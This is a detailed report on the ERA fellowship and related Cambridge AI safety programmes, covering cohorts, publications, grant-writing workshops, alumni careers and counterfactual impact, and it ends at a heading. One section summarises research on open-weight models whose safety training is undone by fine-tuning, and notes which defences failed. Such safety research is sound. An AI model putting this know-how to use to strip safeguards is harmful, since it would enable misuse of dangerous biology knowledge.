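Few ERA fellows are Cambridge students. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists two current Cambridge students among 30 people, both doing PhDs. *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists one among 26, and the summer 2026 cohort has two among 24. In total, 5 of the 80 fellows, or about 6%, were Cambridge students. Another seven already had a Cambridge degree, so 15% had studied or were studying at Cambridge. These figures come from the short biographies on ERA's website, which may omit some fellows' Cambridge connections.

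This is probably mainly because ERA recruits worldwide and gives Cambridge students no preference. The timing of the winter rounds is also part of the reason. They fall almost entirely within Cambridge's Lent term, and ERA requires students to arrange a break from their studies. Few undergraduates would miss a whole term for a ten-week project. The summer rounds avoid that problem but have hardly more Cambridge students.

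One of the two Cambridge students in the summer 2026 cohort, Zach Liu, had run CAISH's student committee for a couple of years and had taken part in both ARENA and MARS before joining ERA. The organisers of the Cambridge courses hope for students like him, who start locally and end up doing full-time research. Students can also join ERA without ever having been to a CAISH event, and the same cohort included one from Warwick and one from Arizona.

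## What ERA fellows have produced

ERA asks every fellow for a presentation and a piece of writing at the end of the programme. Only a small part of this becomes public, and there seems to be no complete list. ERA highlights nine papers and reports on its website, two by 2023 fellows and seven by 2024 fellows. By December 2025 it had added none by that summer's fellows. A few other papers credit the fellowship on their title pages or in their declarations. The closing symposium is the best record of the 2022 fellows' work.

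| Cohort | Fellows | Talks | Confirmed papers and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Perhaps 6 to 15 | Some on YouTube | None known |
| 2022 | About 24 | 19 projects, 14 of them on YouTube | One report and one policy briefing |
| 2023 | 31 | Unknown | Two |
| 2024 | 28 | Unknown | Eight |
| Summer 2025 | 30 | Unknown | Two, and some influence on a third |
| Winter 2026 | 26 | At least one, at Meridian | None known, but one online post |
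| Summer 2026 | 24 | Unknown | None yet |

The figures in the last column are minimums, since fellows may publish without mentioning ERA. Judging by their titles, five of the ten items from 2023 and 2024 are about governance, four are experiments on language models and one is a survey.

### The 2022 symposium

CERI's fellows presented their work on 5 September 2022. *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* (Aldred, 2022) lists 19 projects by 21 fellows. Six were about AI, four about biological risks, four about nuclear war, two about climate change and three about other subjects. CERI had expected about ten AI fellows, so AI took up less of the programme than planned, although two of the other projects also concerned AI systems.

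Five talks are missing from the public recordings "on account of infohazards or other reasons". An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread. One of the missing talks was about how companies should share the work of complying with an article of the EU's AI Act. That topic poses little danger, so some of the talks were probably left out for other reasons.

Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney studied how companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. As synthetic DNA becomes cheaper and easier to obtain, researchers can develop vaccines faster, but someone could also try to recreate an eradicated pathogen. Pálya and Delaney reviewed the available and emerging screening methods to find out whether companies could technically follow the existing guidance. List-based screening compares an order with known dangerous sequences. The main alternative uses machine learning to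 predict what a sequence would do, so in principle it can flag a dangerous sequence that is on no list.

By December the pair had written a policy briefing and were preparing an academic review, according to *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose researchers had mentored some of the fellows. CSER described the comparison but did not report its result. A review of existing methods is about the right size for ten weeks because it needs no laboratory and the researchers can stop at a sensible point if time runs out.

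Peter Rautenbach finished a full report that year on machine learning in nuclear command. False alarms are an old problem in nuclear early warning. Rautenbach argued that technical flaws in machine-learning systems could make it worse in ways that are hard to notice, and recommended training operators in the systems' limits.

### What the 2024 fellows planned and what they published

ERA's *Our Fellows* lists a project title for each of the 28 people in the 2024 cohort. Nine of them have work among ERA's highlights, but only five appear there for something close to their listed project. Tom Reed's project was about using code to make language models' answers more faithful, and Jack Miller's was about how models make ethical decisions. Both appear in the highlights for a paper on how countries could verify international agreements on AI. Reed also wrote about companies' decisions on model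 access with Edward Kembery, whose project was on that subject.

ERA tells applicants that several fellows take up group side projects once they reach Cambridge. Judging by the 2024 record, these projects seem to account for a good part of the published work. That is a reason to bring fellows together in one office, and it also makes the list of project titles a poor guide to what a cohort will publish.

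Severin Field's survey of AI experts did follow his listed project. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) declares ERA's funding, and Field told participants that he was running the study during the fellowship. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone gives to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. Participants spent up to ten minutes answering questions about their familiarity with AI and AI safety, and up to five reading a short excerpt, such as one from an account of how AI could become dangerous. Field collected no personal information, which may have encouraged franker answers but meant he could not contact participants later to see whether the excerpt had a lasting effect. The paper came out in February 2025, about six months after the fellowship.

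Joschka Braun worked on steering, in which researchers add a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal state while it answers, to push it towards a certain kind of behaviour. His master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), starts from the problem that steering works on average but the size of its effect varies. It is dated June 2025 and was posted online in February 2026. The fellowship may well have helped him choose the subject, which is close to his 2024 ERA project, but the only supervisors on the title page are his Tübingen examiners, so the thesis does not count as ERA output.

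### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

The most ambitious paper connected with ERA is also the hardest to credit to the fellowship. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests and watch for misuse, but it loses that control when it releases the model, and users can then undo the safety training by training the model a little further (fine-tuning). Researchers had consistently undone existing safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether a model would resist this for longer if dangerous material had been left out of its original training data.

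They chose biology with possible uses in weapons as their example and filtered the training text in stages.

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was 91.58% of the main training set.
3. A small classifier, which the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the flagged documents and judged whether they were really about the unwanted subjects. An ordinary article on hospital hygiene might use several of the terms.

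The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training a model. In their strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had flagged.

They then trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. Each model had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. They tested the models with a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that tends to go with dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. They trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50%.

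The filtered models did badly on this test but matched the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They still lacked the knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what the earlier safeguards withstood. That much text would fill over 2,000 ordinary books, so a casual user could not easily put the knowledge back.

A filtered model can still use information that a user supplies with the question or that it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this weakness by adding an existing method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, but none of their defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information with the question. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology left in its training text, and experiments on small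 models cannot rule that out.

The paper's title page lists EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute, but not ERA. According to ERA, Kyle O'Brien had just finished a contract with both organisations when he became a fellow in summer 2025. The paper appeared in August, at most two months after he arrived. That is too short a time to filter the data, train the models and write up the results, so the research must have been largely complete before the fellowship.

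ERA still had some effect on *Deep Ignorance*, though probably more on who read it than on what was in it. In a testimonial published by ERA, an unnamed 2025 fellow says the fellowship had "a big counterfactual impact" on the paper and on how the team publicised it, because advice from ERA's staff, speakers and fellows persuaded them to show the work to people at the leading AI companies. The fellow is almost certainly O'Brien, the only 2025 fellow among the paper's ten researchers.

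O'Brien's official ERA project was called "Deep Forgetting". The title suggests that he planned to run the usual training step in reverse, presumably only on dangerous text, to make the network worse at handling it. No paper from this project is known.

### How much outside testers should see

Jake Charnock's project is a clearer case of work that began at ERA, which listed it in 2025 as "Mandating scalable structured access for frontier models". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) presented the result on 21 January, five months after the fellowship ended. Charnock and O'Brien, who worked on it together, both gave ERA as their affiliation.

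Charnock and colleagues defined three levels of access for outside groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. AI companies increasingly ask such groups to test new models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for testers to have "appropriate" access but does not explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues read published test reports, existing standards and earlier research, and consulted experts. They considered access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately.

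| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Where it might suit | Wording in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal, such as the topics left out of training | Minor updates and low-risk models | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Also see some internal numbers and fine-tune the model | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | Large gains in ability | "The state of the art" |
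| AL3 | See and change everything inside the model | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | Step-changes in ability, or when release depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

Seeing inside a model helps testers. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts. A tester who can only ask questions needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the company also shows the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, the tester can calculate the chance of that answer directly.

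Charnock and colleagues also argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. The code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most tests, but outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Companies have reasons to be careful with outside testers, who could leak trade secrets or, in an extreme case, misuse a version of the model without its safeguards. Supporting them also takes staff time. Longer tests can delay a release, and the model may change during testing, so the testers examine a different version from the one the public gets. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries already give outside auditors access under confidentiality agreements, through temporary accounts and in supervised reading rooms. They concede that some of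 the technical tools for sharing a model safely are not yet practical at scale.

The paper has no experiments, and its link between the levels and the code's wording is the researchers' own reading. The scheme is also circular, because the right level depends on how risky a model is, which the tests are supposed to find out. A company that believes its update is minor would offer AL1, and testers at that level are the least able to prove it wrong. A regulator could avoid this by requiring AL2 unless the company shows that the update is minor, but Charnock and colleagues describe the levels without proposing such a rule. Their table is still useful because it gives regulators terms they could use to write one.

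### Which jobs AI could take over

Jacob Schaal published *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* in October 2025, about two months after he finished the same fellowship. His co-authors were his mentor, Herbie Bradley, and his research manager, Nandini Shiralkar, who founded ERA. Schaal (2025) wanted to predict which jobs AI could eventually automate, regardless of what it can do today.

He began with Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. Computers beat the best Go players before robots could reliably tidy a room. One explanation is that evolution has refined movement and vision for far longer than mathematical ability. People should therefore differ widely in skills that evolved late and very little in older ones, so wide variation in a skill is a sign that machines can learn it.

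Schaal added three factors: how much digital training data a task has, how much it relies on know-how that people cannot easily write down, and how well suited the brain is to it compared with a neural network. He had language models score all four factors for about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. A person making one judgement a minute would need about 32 full-time weeks to make all 76,000, four times the length of the fellowship.

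Management, science and engineering ranked as the occupations most exposed to AI, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Exposure rose with pay, so AI might narrow wage gaps if it replaces workers. Unwritten know-how also rose with pay. This fits evidence that AI is hurting junior workers most, since they have had less time to acquire that know-how.

Schaal checked the index against an influential one by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had assessed whether GPT-4 could help someone do each task in half the time. The correlation was 0.72, so each index accounts for about half the variation in the other. When Schaal used different reasoning models to do the scoring, their results correlated at more than 0.8.

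These figures show that the scoring method is stable, but they don't show that the predictions are right, which will have to be tested against employment over the next decade. Language models did at least part of the scoring for both indices, so the two may share the same mistakes. Schaal also set out to measure something more lasting than current ability, and the better his index agrees with one based on GPT-4, the less clear it is that he succeeded. Indices from before large language models showed no positive relationship with his. He takes this as a sign that automation has changed direction, but he also admits that the disagreement raises doubts about the whole research area.

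### What fits into eight or ten weeks

ERA says on its website that fellows "develop and complete" a research project in ten weeks. That is true of the presentations and probably of many unpublished drafts, but not of the confirmed papers. Field, Schaal and Charnock did their projects at ERA but published two to six months later, and O'Brien had done most of his research before he arrived. ERA also says that many alumni "have gone on to" publish at conferences such as NeurIPS, which describes the timing more accurately. It does not name the conference for any of the nine works it highlights.

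An ERA fellow working alone and full-time for eight weeks has about 320 hours, including talks and workshops. A MARS team of four, working part-time for thirteen weeks, has at least 416 hours, though they are more scattered. Fellows would not have had time to train new models, which helps to explain why the projects they turned into papers rely on reading, a short questionnaire or a language model that does the repetitive work.

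Most projects have left no public trace. ERA's summer 2025 list has 28 projects by 30 fellows, and two of the projects have papers that credit ERA. The true number of publications is probably higher, because projects change and become hard to find by title. For example, in an earlier version of the list, Liam Epstein's project was on how the United States could use other countries' dependence on its AI technology. In the later version, he was studying whether private citizens could help enforce export controls by suing on the government's behalf.

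Some of the work may never have been meant for the public. A governance fellow might write a memo for a few officials or spend the summer on interviews. Aris Richardson, a 2023 fellow who studied the supply of computer chips, said that ERA had given her "the time and legitimacy to speak to experts" (Trinity College, Cambridge, *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship*). Other fellows probably found that their question was too hard or had already been answered.

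The summer 2026 cohort finished on 11 September, so it is too soon to judge its work. If its members take as long to publish as Schaal, Charnock and Field did, their papers should appear between November and next March. The winter cohort has had time to publish, but ERA lists its members without project titles, which makes their work hard to find. The only known public work by that group is Henry Colbert's post on inoculation prompting, which he presented at Meridian in the spring.

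Shiralkar's view that publication was not the main aim dated back to CERI. In 2022 Aldred wrote that CERI's theory was more about training future researchers than about what they produced over the summer. This is a reasonable aim for an eight-week programme, and a fellow can learn a great deal from a project that fails. But it means the case for the fellowship rests mainly on what the fellows did afterwards.

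## What participants do afterwards

People who finish MARS or an ERA fellowship usually know the main arguments in AI safety, have worked on one project and have met a few dozen people in the field. That may not be enough to get a research job. To carry on independently, they need a grant, and to win one they need a proposal, a budget and preferably somewhere to work. A participant in the 2023 ARENA bootcamp wrote in a comment on ARENA's report about that bootcamp that they had spent several months with little or no funding for alignment work. They were applying to several laboratories, but thought there was a good chance that they would take a job making AI systems more capable instead.

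In its July 2025 job advert, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) said its goal was "a reliable pipeline from education to real jobs". Meridian had tried to improve the last part of that pipeline in April 2025.

### A week for writing grant proposals

Meridian and CAISH invited about 30 researchers to Cambridge from 6 to 12 April 2025. They wanted people who had finished a programme such as MATS, MARS or ERA, as well as doctoral students and academics considering a move into AI safety. Meridian paid for travel, accommodation and meals. Each team was to leave with a finished proposal for Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for AI safety research, which closed on 15 April.

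1. On days 1 and 2, participants discussed research directions and met possible collaborators through "speed cofounder matching".
2. On day 3 they formed teams and settled on a project.
3. On days 4 and 5 they learned how to write a grant application and drafted one.
4. On day 6 they presented the draft to other participants and to experts, who criticised it.
5. On day 7 they made the final corrections.

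People who had met on Sunday chose their team on Tuesday and finished the proposal on Saturday, which is very fast for a group that might then spend months working together. Those who won funding could return to work at Meridian, which offered help with visas, accommodation, research management and administration.

Meridian does not seem to have announced how many proposals succeeded. The only count comes from the creator of *What percentage of Meridian Visiting Researcher Programs full proposals will receive Open*, a question on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events with play money. According to the creator, Open Philanthropy had accepted two of the participants' eight proposals and rejected three by 1 July 2025. Two were still awaiting a decision, and the creator could not find out what had happened to the last one.

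The question resolved at 25%, but two of the five proposals with known outcomes (40%) succeeded. If the other three had later succeeded too, the overall rate would have been 63%. The count excludes any applications that participants made on their own. If each team had three or four members, the two successful proposals would have paid for six to eight of about 30 people.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Meridian — Operating Costs*, it gave Meridian a three-year grant of £717,807 in September 2024. It then judged the proposals that people wrote there.

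### Would alumni have been better off with something longer?

In a reply to the announcement, Ryan, who worked at MATS, said a "grantwriting bootcamp" would not help most MATS alumni. He thought they would gain more from another 6 to 12 months of research with a mentor, a PhD or postdoc, or a start-up incubator that offered seed money and help finding a co-founder.

His main argument was that things other than proposal writing held alumni back. In his experience, they worried most about passing the coding tests at AI companies, then about publishing at good conferences, then about finding more mentorship and collaborators. MATS already made every participant write a research plan that also served as a grant application, and 81% of the alumni who applied for grants or equivalent contract work afterwards had succeeded.

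That 81% is not comparable with Meridian's 25%, because MATS counted individuals who had just spent months on mentored research and could apply to more than one funder, while the Manifold question was about teams applying to one. But the contrast supports Ryan's view that a good project is easier to fund than a well-written plan.

He also asked where successful applicants would work, who would advise them during the project and who would employ them when the money ran out. He thought most people and projects would do better inside an effective organisation than independently, and hoped that Open Philanthropy would spend more of the $40 million on setting up such organisations.

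Olivia, replying for Meridian, agreed that a week could not replace a longer programme. She said Meridian had put the week together quickly with money it already had, and hoped to offer funded research posts later. She expected the week to introduce people who would otherwise not have met, and to help establish Cambridge as a smaller centre alongside Berkeley and London. Participants who won funding could use Meridian's office, and Meridian planned mentorship beyond the week. She conceded that the programme did not directly address coding skills or publications, and said "maybe it should".

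Ryan was probably right about MATS alumni, who could apply to MATS's own extension programme. Someone who had just finished MARS had no extension to apply for, so the week was worth more to them, but they had done perhaps 80 to 150 hours of research, so their proposal was likely to be weaker. Nobody answered Ryan's question about who would employ people afterwards. Olivia herself mentioned "a deficit of full time jobs", and another grant only postpones that problem.

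### The 2026 accelerator and the residencies

Meridian gives researchers time in Cambridge through residencies and helps them find funding through a separate week-long workshop. In 2025, it offered the two together.

The residencies last 3 to 12 months. In its advert for the spring 2026 cohort, Meridian Cambridge offered a workspace, regular meetings with a research manager and support towards publication. This answers Ryan's questions about an office and, to a lesser extent, about advice. Residents can continue an existing project or start a new one. The advert does not mention a stipend, so most residents presumably need their own funding. Meridian says in the advert that visitors report getting more done in a few months there than in a year of working alone, but gives no numbers. Dan Wilhelm, a resident in autumn 2025, said Meridian had given him useful help with grant writing, finding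 collaborators and publication.

The workshop returned in 2026 as Research Accelerator Week, open to technical researchers who applied by a deadline in April. *AI Safety Research Accelerator*, a listing on effective altruism's main website, said participants would have a dedicated route to funding. Meridian would act as fiscal sponsor, so researchers would not need a university or charity to hold their grants. This is more substantial help than advice on wording, because many funders are reluctant to pay individuals directly. Meridian would also automatically consider participants for a residency. An earlier version of the listing said this would happen "upon funding", but an AI tool wrote both versions, so the difference may mean nothing.

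Meridian has not announced how many people took part in 2026, how many received money or how many became residents.

ERA offers its best fellows the funded posts of six months or more described earlier, and in special cases gives a fellow extra money to change career. It has not said how many fellows have received either.

### What CAISH and ERA claim

CAISH claims little about the jobs participants go on to get. In its advert for the third round of MARS, it said that earlier participants had worked with mentors from Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Google DeepMind. These are the mentors' employers, not a list of places where participants later worked. CAISH gave no figure for how many participants had found work in AI safety.

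ERA claims much more for its alumni. It says on its home page that they "now lead work at RAND, the UK AI Security Institute" and elsewhere. In a 2025 hiring document, ERA said that it had supported more than 120 researchers in five years, with "high counterfactual impact on their careers". That number fits the size of its cohorts up to then, but ERA did not explain how it had measured the impact.

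The alumni page published by ERA is more specific. It names 27 people and their employers, whose organisations fall roughly into these groups.

| Kind of organisation | Alumni | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Policy research and advocacy | 12 | Centre for the Governance of AI (4), RAND (2), Institute for Law & AI (2), four others |
| Technical safety research | 7 | Apollo Research, Timaeus, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, four others |
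| Government AI institutes | 4 | UK AI Security Institute (3), US AI Safety Institute (1) |
| Other | 4 | Harvard University, Coefficient Giving, Inference Magazine, the company builder Entrepreneur First |

None of the 27 alumni ERA chose to name is at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, although ERA has drawn mentors from all three. Among these alumni, the fellowship has led more often to policy research than to the big AI companies.

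ERA chose the 27 alumni on its list because they were "actively working on mitigating risks from frontier AI", so the list excludes anyone who had left the field. They are at most 14% of the 200 or more fellows ERA says it has supported, and the list has no information about the others. It also omits job titles and starting dates, so readers cannot tell which alumni "lead" anything.

Some entries are out of date. The list puts Claire Dennis at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but her profile on the same page gives Microsoft as her current employer. In an unsigned testimonial, a 2023 fellow wrote that they would very probably not have had their job without ERA. An older version of the page attributed the remark to Iyngkarran Kumar, then a research assistant at the Transformative Futures Institute. He has since moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the testimonial refers to an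 earlier job than the one ERA now lists for him.

ERA's alumni page doesn't name any organisation that an alumnus has founded. The closest case is Jack Miller, through his connection to Entrepreneur First, which helps people find co-founders and start companies.

### Some careers in more detail

Public pages show what a few participants did afterwards. They are not a representative sample, because when someone leaves AI safety, both they and ERA have less reason to write about it.

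In late 2023 ERA profiled six former fellows, warning that they were not representative and that the profiles did not prove impact. Three of the six fellows are on today's list of 27. Dennis had studied climate policy at Princeton and moved into AI governance around the time of her fellowship. Kumar had already spent two years reading about AI risk at Durham, where he organised a reading group and wrote his dissertation on interpretability. Catherine Brewer joined ERA after her first year at Oxford, then did a summer fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the MLAB bootcamp. She now works for Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

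Two of the other three worked on subjects outside AI. Sarah Weiler, who had studied nuclear risk, was a data scientist at the European Commission, working on early warning of conflicts. Ximena, who had studied disaster risk, hoped to work on climate risk. Charlie Harrison, who had studied protests against AI, was not sure he would stay in the field. Their absence from the current list does not show that they left the field, since ERA may have picked other people.

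As a fellow in 2022, Oscar Delaney reviewed ways to screen DNA orders. He now works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. According to ERA, Kyle O'Brien lost his job in early 2025 and was already doing AI safety research full-time before he became a fellow.

In *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a winter 2026 fellow who had moved from physics and machine learning in industry described a two-day alignment workshop in London in March 2026. The fellow had three or four scheduled conversations a day and met a researcher who suggested working together after the fellowship. A contact like that may well lead to a job, but a count of publications would not include it.

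Several programmes could count the same person as a success. Brewer is an alumna of MLAB and of the fellowships run by CERI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Zach Liu ran CAISH's student committee, took part in ARENA and MARS, and joined ERA in 2026. If Liu goes on to a good research job, all four programmes could truthfully list him as a success. Adding up their lists would count him four times and wouldn't show which programme had mattered.

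### How much would have happened anyway?

To support its claim of "high counterfactual impact", ERA would need to know what its alumni would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, but a programme could estimate it from what similar people who did not take part went on to do. The following figures are invented.

1. A programme admits 30 fellows, and two years later 18 of them work in AI safety. An alumni page would report 18.
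2. The programme also traces 30 applicants who reached the final interview and narrowly missed a place. Of these, 12 work in AI safety. The fellows would probably have done about as well without the programme, so it has added about 6 people, or one for every five fellows.
3. Suppose that 4 of those 6 took jobs that another capable applicant would otherwise have filled. The field has then gained 2 people, plus however much better the other 4 are than the people they beat.

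The third step depends on whether the field is short of jobs or of good candidates. If employers cannot fill their vacancies, almost all of the 6 are a gain to the field. If, as Ryan argued, there are far too few jobs, many of the 6 have taken jobs that other candidates would have filled. A programme could then do more by helping people found organisations than by training more applicants.

The comparison is also quite sensitive to chance. With 30 people in each group, the measured difference of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 25 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. With 150 in each group and the same rates, the margin would fall to about 11 points, and it would be fairly safe to conclude that the programme had made some difference.

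ERA has had enough fellows for a test of this size, and plenty of rejected applicants. *My First AI Safety Workshop* puts its acceptance rate below 1%, which would mean more than 2,600 applicants for the 26 places in winter 2026. ERA now interviews about a fifth of its applicants, so with that many it would interview and then reject several hundred people a round. Comparing fellows with the best of these people would make ERA look a little more effective than it is, because the fellows would be slightly stronger to begin with. ERA could avoid this bias by choosing at random among borderline candidates.

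Testimonials are a poor substitute, but they suggest what kind of effect to look for. A 2023 fellow wrote that ERA had "significantly fast-tracked" their path into AI governance. That describes someone who was already heading into the field and got there sooner, which is worth something, but less than a career that would not otherwise have happened. Kumar's remark is about one particular job, and given what he had done at Durham, he would probably have found another in the same field.

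### What ARENA could measure

ARENA's 2023 edition trained participants for six weeks in London, and its organisers, Kathryn O'Rourke and Callum McDougall, reported on it in detail. At the end of the programme, they asked participants how much they agreed with statements about their careers.

| Statement (shortened) | Strongly agreed | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have practical skills that I would need in my ideal job | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
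| I have more valuable connections in the field | 13 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| I have a clearer idea of independent research | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| I have learned what was holding back my career plans | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| I am more confident that I am a good fit for alignment | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Participants were more confident that they had gained skills and contacts than that they suited the work. Programme staff can collect these answers on the last day and use them to improve the course. Participants also gave 8 out of 10 to the statement that they could not have learned the material on transformers and interpretability without ARENA. This rating estimates ARENA's counterfactual effect on knowledge, not on careers, and it comes from people who had just spent six weeks there. O'Rourke and McDougall acknowledged that the effect was hard to measure because other courses and online material existed.

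Employment outcomes take longer to appear. OpenAI had already hired one participant for a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, and another had reached Google DeepMind's final interview round. But many participants were undergraduates who would not start work for a year or two. ARENA planned to contact everyone after about six months.

One reader objected that ARENA seemed to have trained "a cohort of potential capabilities researchers", since the same skills can make AI more powerful. McDougall answered that ARENA had selected people who already knew about alignment, and that the median participant put their chance of a career in technical AI safety above 70%. All five full-time participants in the previous edition had gone on to do work that excited him. He said he would change his mind if a significant fraction of either cohort were working on capabilities a year or more later.

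His answer shows a conflict that every such programme faces when recruiting. People who are already committed to safety are less likely to use their training for something else, but they are also more likely to enter the field without the programme. To measure its effect, a programme would therefore have to know how committed participants were before they applied, as well as where they worked later.

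MATS has published the kind of follow-up that ARENA planned. It surveyed and interviewed the 36 participants in its spring 2024 extension about five months after the programme. It found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some work related to it. Three-quarters had published results in some form, and 57% of those who had published had work accepted by a conference. MATS had no comparison group and had selected these participants from a larger cohort, so the figures do not show what the extension added. Unlike an alumni page, they include people who had not found full-time work.

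### What the Cambridge programmes have not published

ERA said in 2023 that it was evaluating its impact internally and "might" publish the result, but it does not seem to have done so. Three years later, outsiders still have no figure for the share of any ERA cohort that works in AI safety.

CAISH has published no employment figures for MARS, the reading groups or the Fast-Track. Its nearest equivalent is feedback from its January 2023 camp, which participants gave before the camp could have affected their careers. Following up MARS participants would be particularly useful, because some join to see whether research suits them. Someone who finds out in three months that it does not has learned something valuable, but would lower the employment rate. CAISH could allow for this by asking participants before and after the round whether they intend to do research.

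## The part played by university staff and departments

Most supervisors of MARS teams and ERA fellows work outside Cambridge. The programmes still use the University's rooms, students and name, and a few of its doctoral students and researchers mentor or teach for them.

### Mentors

ERA's *2024 Mentors*, a page of short biographies that also covers 2023, shows where 27 mentors worked. For MARS, the best evidence is the notices that the Cambridge AI Safety Hub sent to other universities in 2026, and the table covers 15 of the mentors named in them. The table counts doctoral students under their university, even if they also had a job elsewhere. Alan Chan mentored for ERA in both years, so he counts once in each column.

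| Where mentors worked | ERA 2023 | ERA 2024 | MARS V (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Cambridge | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Other universities | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Think tanks and research nonprofits | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Companies | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Other or not stated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| Share from Cambridge | 25% | 13% | 0% |

The figures are rough. ERA had 31 fellows in 2023, and hardly any of the twelve mentors listed for that year worked on climate change or nuclear war, so the list is probably incomplete. One of the biographies is out of date and describes its subject's plans for autumn 2018. For 2024, the Cambridge share would be 19% if it included Fazl Barez, who worked at Oxford but had affiliations with two Cambridge research groups. MARS V had more than 20 projects, and CAISH did not describe all of them in its notices, so the others may include a Cambridge mentor.

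The University of Cambridge was a minor source of mentors. In 2023 it supplied three, the same number as Rethink Priorities, ERA's fiscal sponsor. For the second round of MARS, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub set aside £400 per mentor for travel to Cambridge, which a local academic would not have needed.

The five Cambridge mentors on ERA's lists were also quite junior, and none was a lecturer or professor. Lauro Langosco, Herbie Bradley and Usman Anwar were doctoral students, S. J. Beard was a senior research associate, and Lorenzo Pacchiardi was a research associate.

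ERA and CAISH could therefore replace their Cambridge mentors, and to a large extent they already have. Fellows could then no longer walk across town to talk to a supervisor, and a weekly video call does not quite make up for that.

### The two research centres and Krueger's laboratory

In its call for summer 2024, ERA said it was collaborating with several of the University's research centres. It named the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which studies AI and its effects on society, and David Krueger's AI safety laboratory in the Engineering Department. CSER and CFI are part of the University's Institute for Technology and Humanity. ERA did not mention a formal agreement with any of them. The collaboration probably consisted mostly of individual researchers agreeing to help.

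CSER, which has published the most detailed account of such help, says that three of its researchers and affiliates mentored four of CERI's roughly 24 fellows in 2022. Lalitha Sundaram supervised the two who studied DNA screening, and Haydn Belfield supervised Peter Rautenbach's report on nuclear command. Cecil Abungu worked with Catherine Brewer, who used past changes in state surveillance to predict how AI would change it over the next fifteen years. Few other institutes could have supervised work on biological, nuclear and AI risks in the same summer, so CSER would have been hard to replace at that stage.

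ERA needed this range much less after it dropped the other risks. Its former climate research manager, who objected to the change, pointed out that most of the events that Cambridge's location made possible were about subjects other than AI, and that fellows from every field had attended them. Objections to how ERA uses the University seem to have come only from its former staff, not from Cambridge academics or the student press.

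By January 2026 ERA's home page listed two partners, CFI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. CFI now seems to be ERA's closest tie to the University. Pacchiardi, the 2024 mentor, worked at CFI on testing what AI systems can do, and he is presumably the Lorenzo Pacchiardi who joined Meridian's board in 2026. Lucy Cheke, a senior colleague of his, co-supervised the doctorate of Ben Slater, a 2025 ERA fellow. Jake Charnock took CFI's master's in the ethics of AI before his fellowship and is now a research manager at ERA.

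Krueger's laboratory once looked like the more important partner. It was the only research group that Erlebach named in her 2023 notice. Langosco was one of Krueger's doctoral students, and Barez was an affiliate of the laboratory. Krueger has since moved to Canada. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists him as an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal, and he is a core member of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. He is still affiliated with CSER and, according to MATS's *David Krueger*, also mentors for MATS.

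He probably left after ERA's call for summer 2024, which still named his laboratory. With his departure, ERA lost a partner and a group of nearby people who could mentor its fellows, and CAISH lost a senior researcher who had come to its paper discussions. Even so, CAISH has started four rounds of MARS since then, and ERA has gone from one fellowship round a year to two. ERA still has some connection to Krueger through David Williams-King, one of its current research managers, who has worked with him and done research at Mila.

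### A lecture course without credit

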